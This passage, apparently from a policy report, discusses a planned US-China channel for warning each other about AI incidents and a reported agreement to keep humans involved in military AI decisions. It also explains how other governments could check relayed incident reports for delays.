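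The channel still appears to be a plan. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to establish it and that a summit in Shenzhen would advance the wider dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that neither government had disclosed who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow a warning. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI,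 according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel between Washington and Beijing would not give Australia or Brazil any right to the warnings sent through it. A government that receives a relayed report should ask for the developer's original text, because a summary may leave out facts the developer included. It should also ask when the developer discovered the incident, when the developer told its home government and when that government passed the report on. Those dates would show whether the developer or its home government caused a delay.
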